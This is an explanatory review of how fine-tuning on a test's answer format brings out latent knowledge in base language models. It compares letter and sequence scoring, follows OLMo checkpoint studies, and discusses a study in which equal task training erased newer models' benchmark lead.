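# Fine-tuning on a task's answer format: how far it brings out what a language model already knows, and how the gain depends on the base model

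## Knowing an answer and giving it in the required form

Format-specific fine-tuning is short further training of a language model on examples in the exact question-and-answer form that a test uses. It often raises the model's score on that test sharply, in some cases from the level of blind guessing. Many researchers read the rise as evidence that the model already had the knowledge but could not yet give it in the required form. Getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has is called *elicitation*, while training that gives it new knowledge or skill is called *teaching*. Either could raise the score. The gain differs a great deal between models and tends to shrink or vanish in those that had learned little about the subject beforehand. This is roughly what we would expect if format training elicits rather than teaches, though a small gain could have other causes.

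### Base models and ways of changing their answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust them to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. A *base model* is a language model after pretraining and before any training to follow instructions or do a particular task. Pretraining does not single out answering as the right way to continue after a question. In ordinary text, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question or the rest of a quiz, and a base model gives all of these some probability.

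Saying that such a model "knows" the capital of France means that its weights hold enough information to make "Paris" more probable than the wrong answers under at least one way of asking. Such information is *latent knowledge* when the model's ordinary answers do not reliably show it.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If the set covers many kinds of request, this is called instruction tuning, and it turns a base model into an assistant. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, distinguish format training from instruction tuning. They fine-tune a partly trained model lightly before a test to find out what it can do, and are not interested in the fine-tuned model as a product.

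Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition, called an adapter, to some of them. For example, if a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then changes the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 0.4% of the original count. An adapter this small has some room for new facts, but not much, so it appeals to researchers who want to bring out what a model already knows without teaching it more.

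Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The tester puts a few solved examples before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. The choice of examples still matters. For *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) picked five examples per test by hand, partly to avoid sets in which four of the five answers are "A".

### What counts as an answer format

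The most familiar required form is an option letter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the basics of early literacy, instructs the model to give only the letter and "Stop exactly after the letter." Its short-answer questions call for one to three words without explanation. When a simple text-matching rule cannot parse a multiple-choice reply, a second language model judges whether the reply indicates the right letter. Without this fallback, a test would count some right answers as wrong.

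Two other formats matter for later experiments. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. It appears throughout the training of instruction-tuned models, but a base model's training may not have included it. Many mathematics tests require the final result in a box made with a LaTeX typesetting command, so that a program can find and check it. A correct number left in the middle of a sentence gets no credit.

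### One question marked in two ways

Gu and colleagues illustrate multiple-choice testing with a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. The options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz.

*Label scoring* puts the question and all four lettered options in the prompt, ends it with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. In the notation of Bunn and colleagues, for a question x with options c₁ to cₙ and letters s₁ to sₙ, the model's answer is

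ŝ = argmaxₛ P(s | x, (s₁, c₁), …, (sₙ, cₙ)),

that is, whichever letter s has the highest probability given everything in the prompt.

*Sequence scoring* leaves the options out of the prompt. The tester appends each option's text to the question in turn and computes how probable the model finds it:

ĉ = argmax over options c of P(c | x).

If an option has several tokens, P(c | x) is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so longer options tend to get lower probabilities, and testers often correct for length. Gu and colleagues divide the log probability by the number of characters on some tests and use other corrections, or none, on the rest.

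Here are invented probabilities for a base model that has the fact and lacks the format:

| Option | Probability of the letter, options listed | Probability of the text, options not listed |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B. iron | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C. magma | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| D. quartz | 0.14 | 0.01 |

With the same weights, the model gets the question right under sequence scoring, where its highest-scoring answer is "iron", and wrong under label scoring, where its highest-scoring answer is "A".

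### Symbol binding and label bias

The invented model lacks *symbol binding*, the skill of linking an answer such as "iron" to its option letter and giving the letter. The term comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, options A to C are pizza, a lollipop and French beans. GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020, gave "A" the highest probability. It did so again after pizza and French beans swapped places, although "A" now meant French beans.

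They also compared GPT-3 with a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the best form of sequence scoring gave 57.4% for GPT-3 and 58.4% for the further-trained model, while label scoring gave 41.4% and 77.4%. The later training thus raised the label score by 36 points and the sequence score by only one, a clear example of a format gain. The results on the other two tests were less clear-cut. On school reading comprehension, for instance, the best sequence score also rose, from 57.2% to 66.8%.

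A test that requires no outside knowledge isolates the skill better. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tried could answer "yellow" every time. When the prompt listed four colours and asked for the letter, some of them failed, and the format must have caused that failure. Olmo 7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near chance to near 100% on the lettered version between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some of its checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) from that range still did poorly on harder tests.

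Evidence from inside the network also suggests that, in at least two models, choosing the content and attaching the letter are separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on two models answering lettered science questions. They then reassigned the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Right after the last option, the probes could still recover the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could recover the new letter but not the position. Both models handle the format well, so it is a further inference that a base model which fails at letters chooses the content but fails to attach the letter.

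A model that cannot match letters to answers still has to rank the letters, and it tends to favor some of them whatever answers they label, which is called *label bias*. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters. The base model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On MMLU as published, it scored 53.1%. The score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D.

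Very small models can choose a letter out of habit, without knowing the answer. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested SmolLM2-135M, an instruction-tuned model with 135 million weights, on pairs of one correct and one made-up answer. When choosing by letter, the model scored 97.5% with the correct answer always first and 0.5% with the order reversed. Sequence scoring gave 47.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so this test shows no sign of knowledge that better matching of letters to answers could bring out.

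Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* that the bias persists even after supervised fine-tuning, and traced it mainly to weak symbol binding. To reduce it, their method trains the model on the text of the options as well as the letter.

### Why sequence scoring is no clean measure of knowledge either

Sequence scoring also has a format problem, because a model's probability is split among synonyms. The difference between the letter score and the text score is therefore not a clean measure of the gain from format. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is just as good an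 answer but isn't on the list, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada", but scores "Canada" higher when the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

Holtzman and colleagues correct for the lower probability of rare wordings by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Without any training, this correction raised the largest GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%.

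Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, bound how much synonyms can affect a model's answer. They add up the probability on all the listed options, and the remainder is the most that unlisted synonyms can have. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the answer. For example, with 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would only reach 0.45. Listing the options in the prompt and adding a solved example shrink the remainder, but listing the options substantially lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict the next token, including OPT 30B and a mid-sized GPT-3.

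Which scoring method gives the higher score depends on the test and the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, averaged results from 22 models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, label scoring gave 89.1% and sequence scoring 62.6%; on HellaSwag, they gave 34.4% and 70.8%. Part of the reason is that some questions make sense only with the options in view ("Which of the following…"), whereas HellaSwag items are passages to continue, which is what models learn to do in pretraining. Model strength also matters. When Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, the weakest 8 scored near chance with label scoring and above chance with sequence scoring, while the strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with label scoring and 69.0% with sequence scoring. Their standard is to report the higher score, which is sensible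 for ranking models but still gives only a lower-bound estimate of what a model knows.

### A simple model of a test score

A little algebra helps to keep knowledge and format apart. Let k be the share of questions whose answer the model knows, e the share of those that it can express in the test's format, and c the chance rate, 0.25 with four options. The formula is an illustration and fits no particular experiment. The model gets k·e of the questions right because it knows the answer and can give it. On the remaining 1 − k·e it guesses, and a share c of the guesses succeed. Adding the two,

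accuracy = k·e + c·(1 − k·e) = c + k·e·(1 − c).

Test theorists have long used curves of this shape. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, uses one with c = 0.25 and a logistic function of the model's ability and the question's difficulty in place of k·e. That curve has no separate term for format, so a model that cannot bind letters to answers would get a low ability estimate.

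Suppose now that training changes e by an amount Δe and leaves k alone. The gain is then k·Δe·(1 − c). Three cases with c = 0.25:

| k | e before and after | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 → 0.95 | 25% | about 68% | about 43 |
| 0.1 | 0 → 0.95 | 25% | about 32% | about 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 → 0.99 | about 91% | about 92% | under 1 |

The model with k = 0.1 learns the format just as well as the one with k = 0.6, but its score rises little because it knows few of the answers. The model with k = 0.9 knows most of the answers, but it also gains little because it was already giving them in the required form before training. A small gain can therefore mean either that the base model is weak or that it picked up the format in pretraining. The score before training helps to tell these apart, since a weak model starts near chance and a model that already has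 the format starts high.

The formula is crude in several ways. It treats knowledge as all or nothing, though a model may know only enough to rule out two options. It assumes that guesses succeed at rate c, but label bias can make that rate badly wrong when the right answers are not evenly spread over the letters. The value of c also depends on how the tester collects the answer. Under label scoring, one letter always scores highest, so a model always gives an answer, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out about a public leaderboard. If the model must write a boxed number, guesses are almost never right, so c is close to 0 and the model with k = 0.6 would rise from 0% to 57%.

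The value of e depends on both the model and the format, so sequence scoring has its own e. Solving the formula for k·e with the OpenBookQA figures from Robinson and colleagues gives about 0.45 by text and 0.70 by letter for the instruction-tuned GPT-3. The text score therefore can't be used as a measure of k, because that would mean the model could express more answers by letter than it knew.

The harder problem is the assumption that k stays put. Allow training to change k by Δk as well, and the gain becomes

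(1 − c)·(k·Δe + e′·Δk),

where k is the value before training and e′ the value of e after it. The term with Δe is elicitation and the term with Δk is teaching. If e starts at 0, the model scores 25% whatever it knows, so the score before training carries no information about k. A model that knew 60% of the answers all along and a model that knew 10% and learned another 50% during training would both go from 25% to 68%. For the second model, about 7 of the 43 points would be elicitation and about 36 teaching.

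We need evidence on whether training leaves k unchanged. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a manner of answering, which implies that Δk is close to zero. Δk may be larger, though, because training examples contain facts as well as answer letters, and a set of science questions used to train the format may teach some science. Even a set without relevant facts could improve a skill that the test draws on, such as comparing options, and it is not obvious whether to count that improvement as knowledge or as format. Bunn and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment on OLMo-1B, a small base model with saved checkpoints, is a good place to start because it applies the same format training to one model at ten stages of pretraining.

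## Format training on successive checkpoints of one model

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. These checkpoints share an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of text, and differ mainly in how much pretraining they have had. They therefore give a cleaner test of how base-model strength matters than unrelated models, which also differ in size, data and training method. If every checkpoint got the same format training and that training alone supplied the answers, all of them would reach about the same score. If format training brings out what a model learned in pretraining, later checkpoints should score higher after it, even when no checkpoint beat guessing before it.

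### Ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B

Bunn and colleagues used ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B, 40,000 steps apart, up to step 400,000. They fine-tuned each one to give the letter of the right option, for 1,000 steps of 32 examples, which makes 32,000 training instances. The examples came from two four-option datasets. SciQ has 11,679 science questions with supporting passages, and SWAG has 73,546 questions that ask which ending best continues a short description of a scene. The main version of the training drew half its examples from each dataset, and two further versions used only one. The researchers then applied label scoring to samples of up to 1,000 questions per test. The last checkpoint scored as follows, in per cent:

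| Test | Chance | Letter, untrained | Letter, 3 solved examples | Sequence scoring, untrained | Letter, trained on both | Letter, SciQ only | Letter, SWAG only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 50.5 |
| SWAG | 25.0 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 44.3 | 81.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 35.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
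| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.8 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.0 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| SocialIQA | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| Copying a colour, 2 options | 50.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Copying a colour, 4 options | 25.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.0 |
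| Copying a colour, 10 options | 10.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 15.0 |

On ARC-Easy, training on both datasets raised the letter score from 24.7%, which is chance, to 57.9%. That is 33 points above the untrained model's letter score and 12 points above its sequence score. The 12-point gain is closer to what format training adds, because the letter score badly understated what the untrained model could do. Even 12 points may be too high, because Bunn and colleagues did not correct their sequence scores for length or for rare wordings. Such corrections can make a large difference, and the sequence score for OpenBookQA is below chance.

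The results across checkpoints are more informative than the last checkpoint alone. On ARC-Easy and on SocialIQA, a test about social situations, the score after format training rose steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint, while all the scores without this training stayed flat or noisy. Since every checkpoint got the same format training, the rise must come from pretraining. But later checkpoints may have learned more from the same 32,000 examples, so the rise doesn't show that pretraining had stored more of the answers. The flat sequence scores are somewhat hard to explain under the elicitation reading, because they should have risen at least a little if the model's knowledge was growing.

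### Format, content or narrow learning

The colour-copying tests give the clearest evidence of a format gain, because they require no outside knowledge and the score with four options rose from 31% to 100%. The evidence from CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions such as "What home entertainment equipment requires cable?", is almost as clear. Training on SciQ alone raised the CommonsenseQA letter score to 49.1%, 15 points above sequence scoring, and SciQ's science passages are unlikely to have taught the model much of the everyday knowledge these questions require.

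A model trained only on SWAG, by contrast, picked the right letter for 81.2% of new SWAG questions, more than twice the sequence score, but with two options it copied the right colour only 60% of the time. What it had learned was largely specific to SWAG rather than a general ability to match answers to letters. Part of it may be a shortcut, because a language model wrote the wrong endings in that dataset and training could teach another model to recognize them.

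The model trained on a mixture of SciQ and SWAG scored 100% with four colours but 85% with ten. Bunn and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of options, since all the training questions had four. But SciQ questions also have four options, and the model trained only on SciQ scored 99% with ten colours, while the one trained only on SWAG scored 15%. The more likely cause is that the SWAG half of the mixture taught a narrower skill. Under either explanation, the errors come from the format, not from missing knowledge.

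PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to reach a practical goal, is the main exception to the pattern. The trained model scored 62.4% by letter, while the untrained model scored 73.4% by sequence. After correction for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 25% and 47% of the answers. The model trained on SciQ alone could copy either of two colours perfectly but scored only 52.2% on PIQA, close to chance. So a model can learn to answer by letter on an easy task and still fail to do so for things that sequence scoring suggests it knows. Some of the sequence score may reflect a preference for natural-sounding wording, but the result still gives reason to doubt that the score after format training fully measures latent knowledge.

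Bunn and colleagues also trained the final checkpoint on between 10 and 50,000 SWAG examples, and scores were still rising at 50,000. A model should need far fewer examples to learn an answer format, so the rise suggests that the model was learning content. However, the experiment used only SWAG, from which the model learned the answer letters poorly even with 32,000 examples, so part of the rise could come from the model learning the format late. Every run also lasted 1,562 steps, so the model saw each example in the smallest set about 5,000 times. That repetition encourages memorization and may have lowered scores at the small end. The same experiment with SciQ would be more informative.

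Most of the 33 points on ARC-Easy seem to come from learning the answer format, since sequence scoring recovers 21 of them without any training. The other 12 could also come from format, from science learned from SciQ, or from the weakness of the sequence baseline.

### How the gain changes along the run

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, followed the same model from almost the start of pretraining. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on 6,000 examples of one task at a time, going through the examples three times, and separately gave each checkpoint general instruction tuning. They sorted the tests into those on which the base model improved during pretraining, such as HellaSwag, and those on which it never did, such as MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average changes from fine-tuning, in points out of 100, were:

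| Pretraining step | Tests on which the base model never improved | Tests on which it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 18,000 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| 342,000 | 28.6 | 0.4 |
| 505,000 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| Final | 29.0 | −0.5 |

In the first group, the gain from fine-tuning is small when the base model is weak, grows about fivefold, and levels off somewhere around step 400,000. This contradicts Sun and Dredze's statement that earlier checkpoints gain more. In the second group, fine-tuning had little left to add. The simple score formula predicts a small gain in both situations, when the base model is weak and when little is left to add. The comparison between the groups is not quite fair, though, because the HellaSwag scores came after general instruction tuning, whereas the MNLI scores came after training on MNLI itself.

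Before fine-tuning, checkpoints from all stages of pretraining scored at chance on MNLI, even with four solved examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones. Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining had been improving the model in a way that showed only after fine-tuning.

When the final base model wrote its answers freely, it scored 0% on MNLI. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels instead raised this to 32.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give, and fine-tuning raised it to 79.2%. Getting the model to produce a valid label therefore explains none of the rise above chance. The remaining 46 points could come from learning which label word goes with which relation, much like symbol binding, or from learning to judge the relations. The second is a serious possibility because the model was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples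 of the task itself.

A further experiment compared three prompts at test time: one that matched the training prompts exactly, one that put the task as a plain instruction, and one that gave only the input. Early checkpoints did well only with the matching prompt. Later checkpoints, and the final version of Llama3-8B, did about as well with the instruction, while the bare input gave the worst results. With a weak base model, the skill gained from fine-tuning depends on the training prompt, so a test that changes the wording will understate it.

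Models trained on one set of paraphrase questions got worse at other sets of paraphrase questions. Models trained to classify lost an average of 61.4% of their score on tasks that require writing text.

### Forecasting when scores leave chance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had already used checkpoints for a different purpose in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. On some tests, models score at chance up to a certain strength and then improve quickly, which researchers call *emergence*. Snell and colleagues wanted to forecast the point where this improvement begins, using models that had not reached it.

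They measured strength by pretraining loss L, the average penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Stronger models have a lower loss. The researchers described scores with a line that stays flat at B until the loss falls below a threshold T, and then climbs with slope A:

score = B + A·max(T − L, 0).

Fine-tuning on MMLU questions, or on a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K, moved the threshold to a higher loss, so weaker models began to beat chance. More examples moved it further. For D examples, they fitted

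T(D) = m·(log D)^α + C,

where m, α and C are constants for each test. Setting D to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. The law predicted that MMLU scores would rise above chance at a loss of 1.855, and the larger models' scores did so at 1.814. The error was below 0.1 on all four tests. The researchers then left the later checkpoints out of the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, it could succeed when the first models above chance had needed 4.3 times as much pretraining compute as the strongest model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, but only 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The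 forecasts can depend heavily on which training sets are included. Without the two smallest, the error for CoLA rose from 0.064 to 0.634.

Some of the results suggest that the threshold shifts because fine-tuning elicits what the model already knows. On MMLU, even the smallest possible LoRA adapter, of rank 1, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning. Part of the apparent emergence on MMLU may also come from models learning to use the answer letters during pretraining, which format training would teach them earlier. But a format should be fully learned after some number of examples, and the fitted law includes no point at which more examples stop moving the threshold. On GSM8K, the prompt for models that had not been fine-tuned already contained six worked solutions, so training on many more probably also taught some mathematics. On MMLU, neither adding solved examples to the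 prompt nor training a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt moved the threshold. Snell and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change already under way.

Later work on a larger model also found that scores after fine-tuning can rise while base scores barely change. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of a model with 30 billion weights. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average base score stayed near 61, while the average after the same fine-tuning at each checkpoint rose from 65.3 to 66.8. In a later stretch, the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9 while base scores again hardly moved. The checkpoint with the best base score was not the best after fine-tuning, and in the later part of the run the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.44. However, the fine-tuning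 covered 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions, which is far more than training on format alone. The base and fine-tuned averages also come from different sets of tests, and the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning to measure chance variation.

A flat base score may also mean that the test is poorly suited to base models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a direct test of software-engineering skills that can distinguish the checkpoints of another 30-billion-weight model without fine-tuning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines the network's internals instead. In an early version of OLMo, the attention pattern needed for copying repeated sequences had formed by 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the study's threshold at 12 billion. Copying is a much simpler skill than answering MMLU questions, but this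 method avoids the risk of teaching the skill while testing for it.

### What one run cannot show

The biggest gap, which also came up with OLMo-1B, is that when later checkpoints score higher after format training, it could mean that they store more answers or that they learn faster. To tell which, researchers would need a test whose answers they know are in the model, or know are absent from it.

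A mid-run checkpoint also differs from a weaker finished model, because developers usually make smaller weight adjustments towards the end of pretraining and the checkpoint has missed that stage. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared models given a complete run of 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at 40 billion tokens of a longer run. Before fine-tuning, the two were almost level on text-completion tests, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After the same fine-tuning, the complete model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test within sixteen attempts, and the checkpoint only 9.4%. Comparing a mid-run checkpoint with a finished model therefore exaggerates the effect of base-model strength. Among complete runs, mathematics scores after fine-tuning still rose with more general pretraining, from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, and then only to 17% at 320 billion.

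This may affect the results of Bunn and colleagues more than they suggest. They describe step 400,000 as the end of a run of 1 trillion tokens, but Sun and Dredze list 3 trillion for the same model and use a checkpoint from step 738,000. So the "final" checkpoint in the first table probably came from the middle of the run.

Very long pretraining, however, can make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B and two larger models. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, pretraining beyond a certain point makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights and more likely to forget. The gain from format training could therefore shrink late in a pretraining run even if the model has lost no knowledge during that run.

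There may also be no single quantity of knowledge for the format to bring out. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model draws on one store of facts, a fact it can give in one format should also appear in any other format it can handle. In 47.9% of the cases that could test this, the fact did not appear when expected. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model writes the answer generally carried over to the other formats, but facts that first appeared in those other formats did not generally carry over to the written ones. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably gave a quarter of the facts that way, so a half-learned format may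 explain some of the failures. If the rest are real, format training may have to teach the model to connect the fact to the answer letter separately for many facts, which makes it harder to distinguish eliciting knowledge from teaching it. The PIQA result is what one would expect in that case.

Results from one training run may also not hold for another run of the same model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten models of each size, trained from different random starting points. The same skill appeared at different times, and in some of the small models it never appeared.

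The training text can also change between checkpoints. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a large jump in scores after brief fine-tuning once pretraining had entered a later, more specialized phase, so the effect of more training cannot be separated from the effect of different training text. Even when the text stays the same, a single run cannot show what happens when a model has seen little of a subject. Testing that requires base models with different pretraining data, and the largest such comparison gives the same task training to 56 of them.

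## The same training given to many base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave the same fine-tuning to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They wanted to explain why base models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones pretrained with as much computing power. The newer models might have learned more, or their developers might have prepared them better for the kinds of questions used in tests.

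Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use *training on the test task* to mean any use of knowledge about the tests while training a model. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in the pretraining text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of text partly by checking which mixtures led to better test scores. This differs from training on the test's own questions, which is generally considered cheating. But a model may still have learned the answer format before anyone fine-tunes it, so some "base models" start with a large advantage on questions with lettered answers.

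### How the newer models lost their lead

To compare models of different sizes, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. This gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, and about 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The two models are about equal by this measure, even though the Llama 2 model has almost nine times as many weights.

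The researchers then fitted the scores with

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·n,

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is the slope after that point. The variable n is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The line has the same shape as the one Snell and colleagues fitted to checkpoints, with compute in place of loss.

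Before fine-tuning, θ, the difference between newer and older models, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of every model for three passes over the data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards θ was half a point on each test, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer models gained comparatively little, while many older ones rose from chance by ten points or more.

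The estimate for GSM8K is less precise than half a point suggests. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the lead remaining after equal training is 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true difference of about 6 points in either direction. For MMLU, the standard error is 0.9, which gives a margin of only about 2 points in either direction.

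The fine-tuning settings might also have suited older models better. To check, the researchers tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, on each newer model and used the best one, leaving the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU difference between newer and older models moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

### Recreating the lead with fine-tuning and with letters

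If training on the test task explains the newer models' lead, researchers should be able to create a similar lead on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models that had at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer one, and fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass through the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the task data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both tests.

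They also trained a classifier to tell two groups of models apart using only their compute and their score. With GSM8K scores, it separated newer from older models with 73.9% accuracy. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. So fine-tuning can produce a lead about as large as the one newer models had. But the classifier could not distinguish an older model that learned mathematics from fine-tuning from a newer one that learned it in pretraining, so the experiment cannot show whether the lead came from format or from skill.

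Changing the answer format gives clearer evidence. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use sequence scoring, and on these tests newer models had no lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as lettered questions like those in MMLU, and also applied sequence scoring to MMLU. The differences between newer and older models, in points, were:

| Test | Sequence scoring, no training | Label scoring, no training | Label scoring, after equal training |
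|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models' advantage appears only when they answer by choosing a letter. If they had memorized test questions and answers during pretraining, they should have led under sequence scoring as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they know more.

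Sequence scoring involves no training, so it cannot have taught the older models anything, yet it already put them level with the newer ones. Fine-tuning on lettered questions then brought the label scores into line with that result. This is the study's strongest evidence that fine-tuning brought out knowledge the models already had. The fine-tuning data also makes teaching a less likely explanation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes the data as mostly reading comprehension, which is a poor source of the academic and professional knowledge in MMLU.

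The same training narrowed the newer models' lead less on some harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU with ten options per question, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Most of the training questions had four options, so the models had practised giving the letters A to D but not E to J. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the same training cut the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, a lead that was no longer statistically significant. Part of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge therefore came from practice with the letters. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, the lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points and remained significant. The researchers suggest that their training data contained too little of the LaTeX notation these problems use, but the newer models may also be better at difficult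 mathematics.

### Why scores still depend on pretraining

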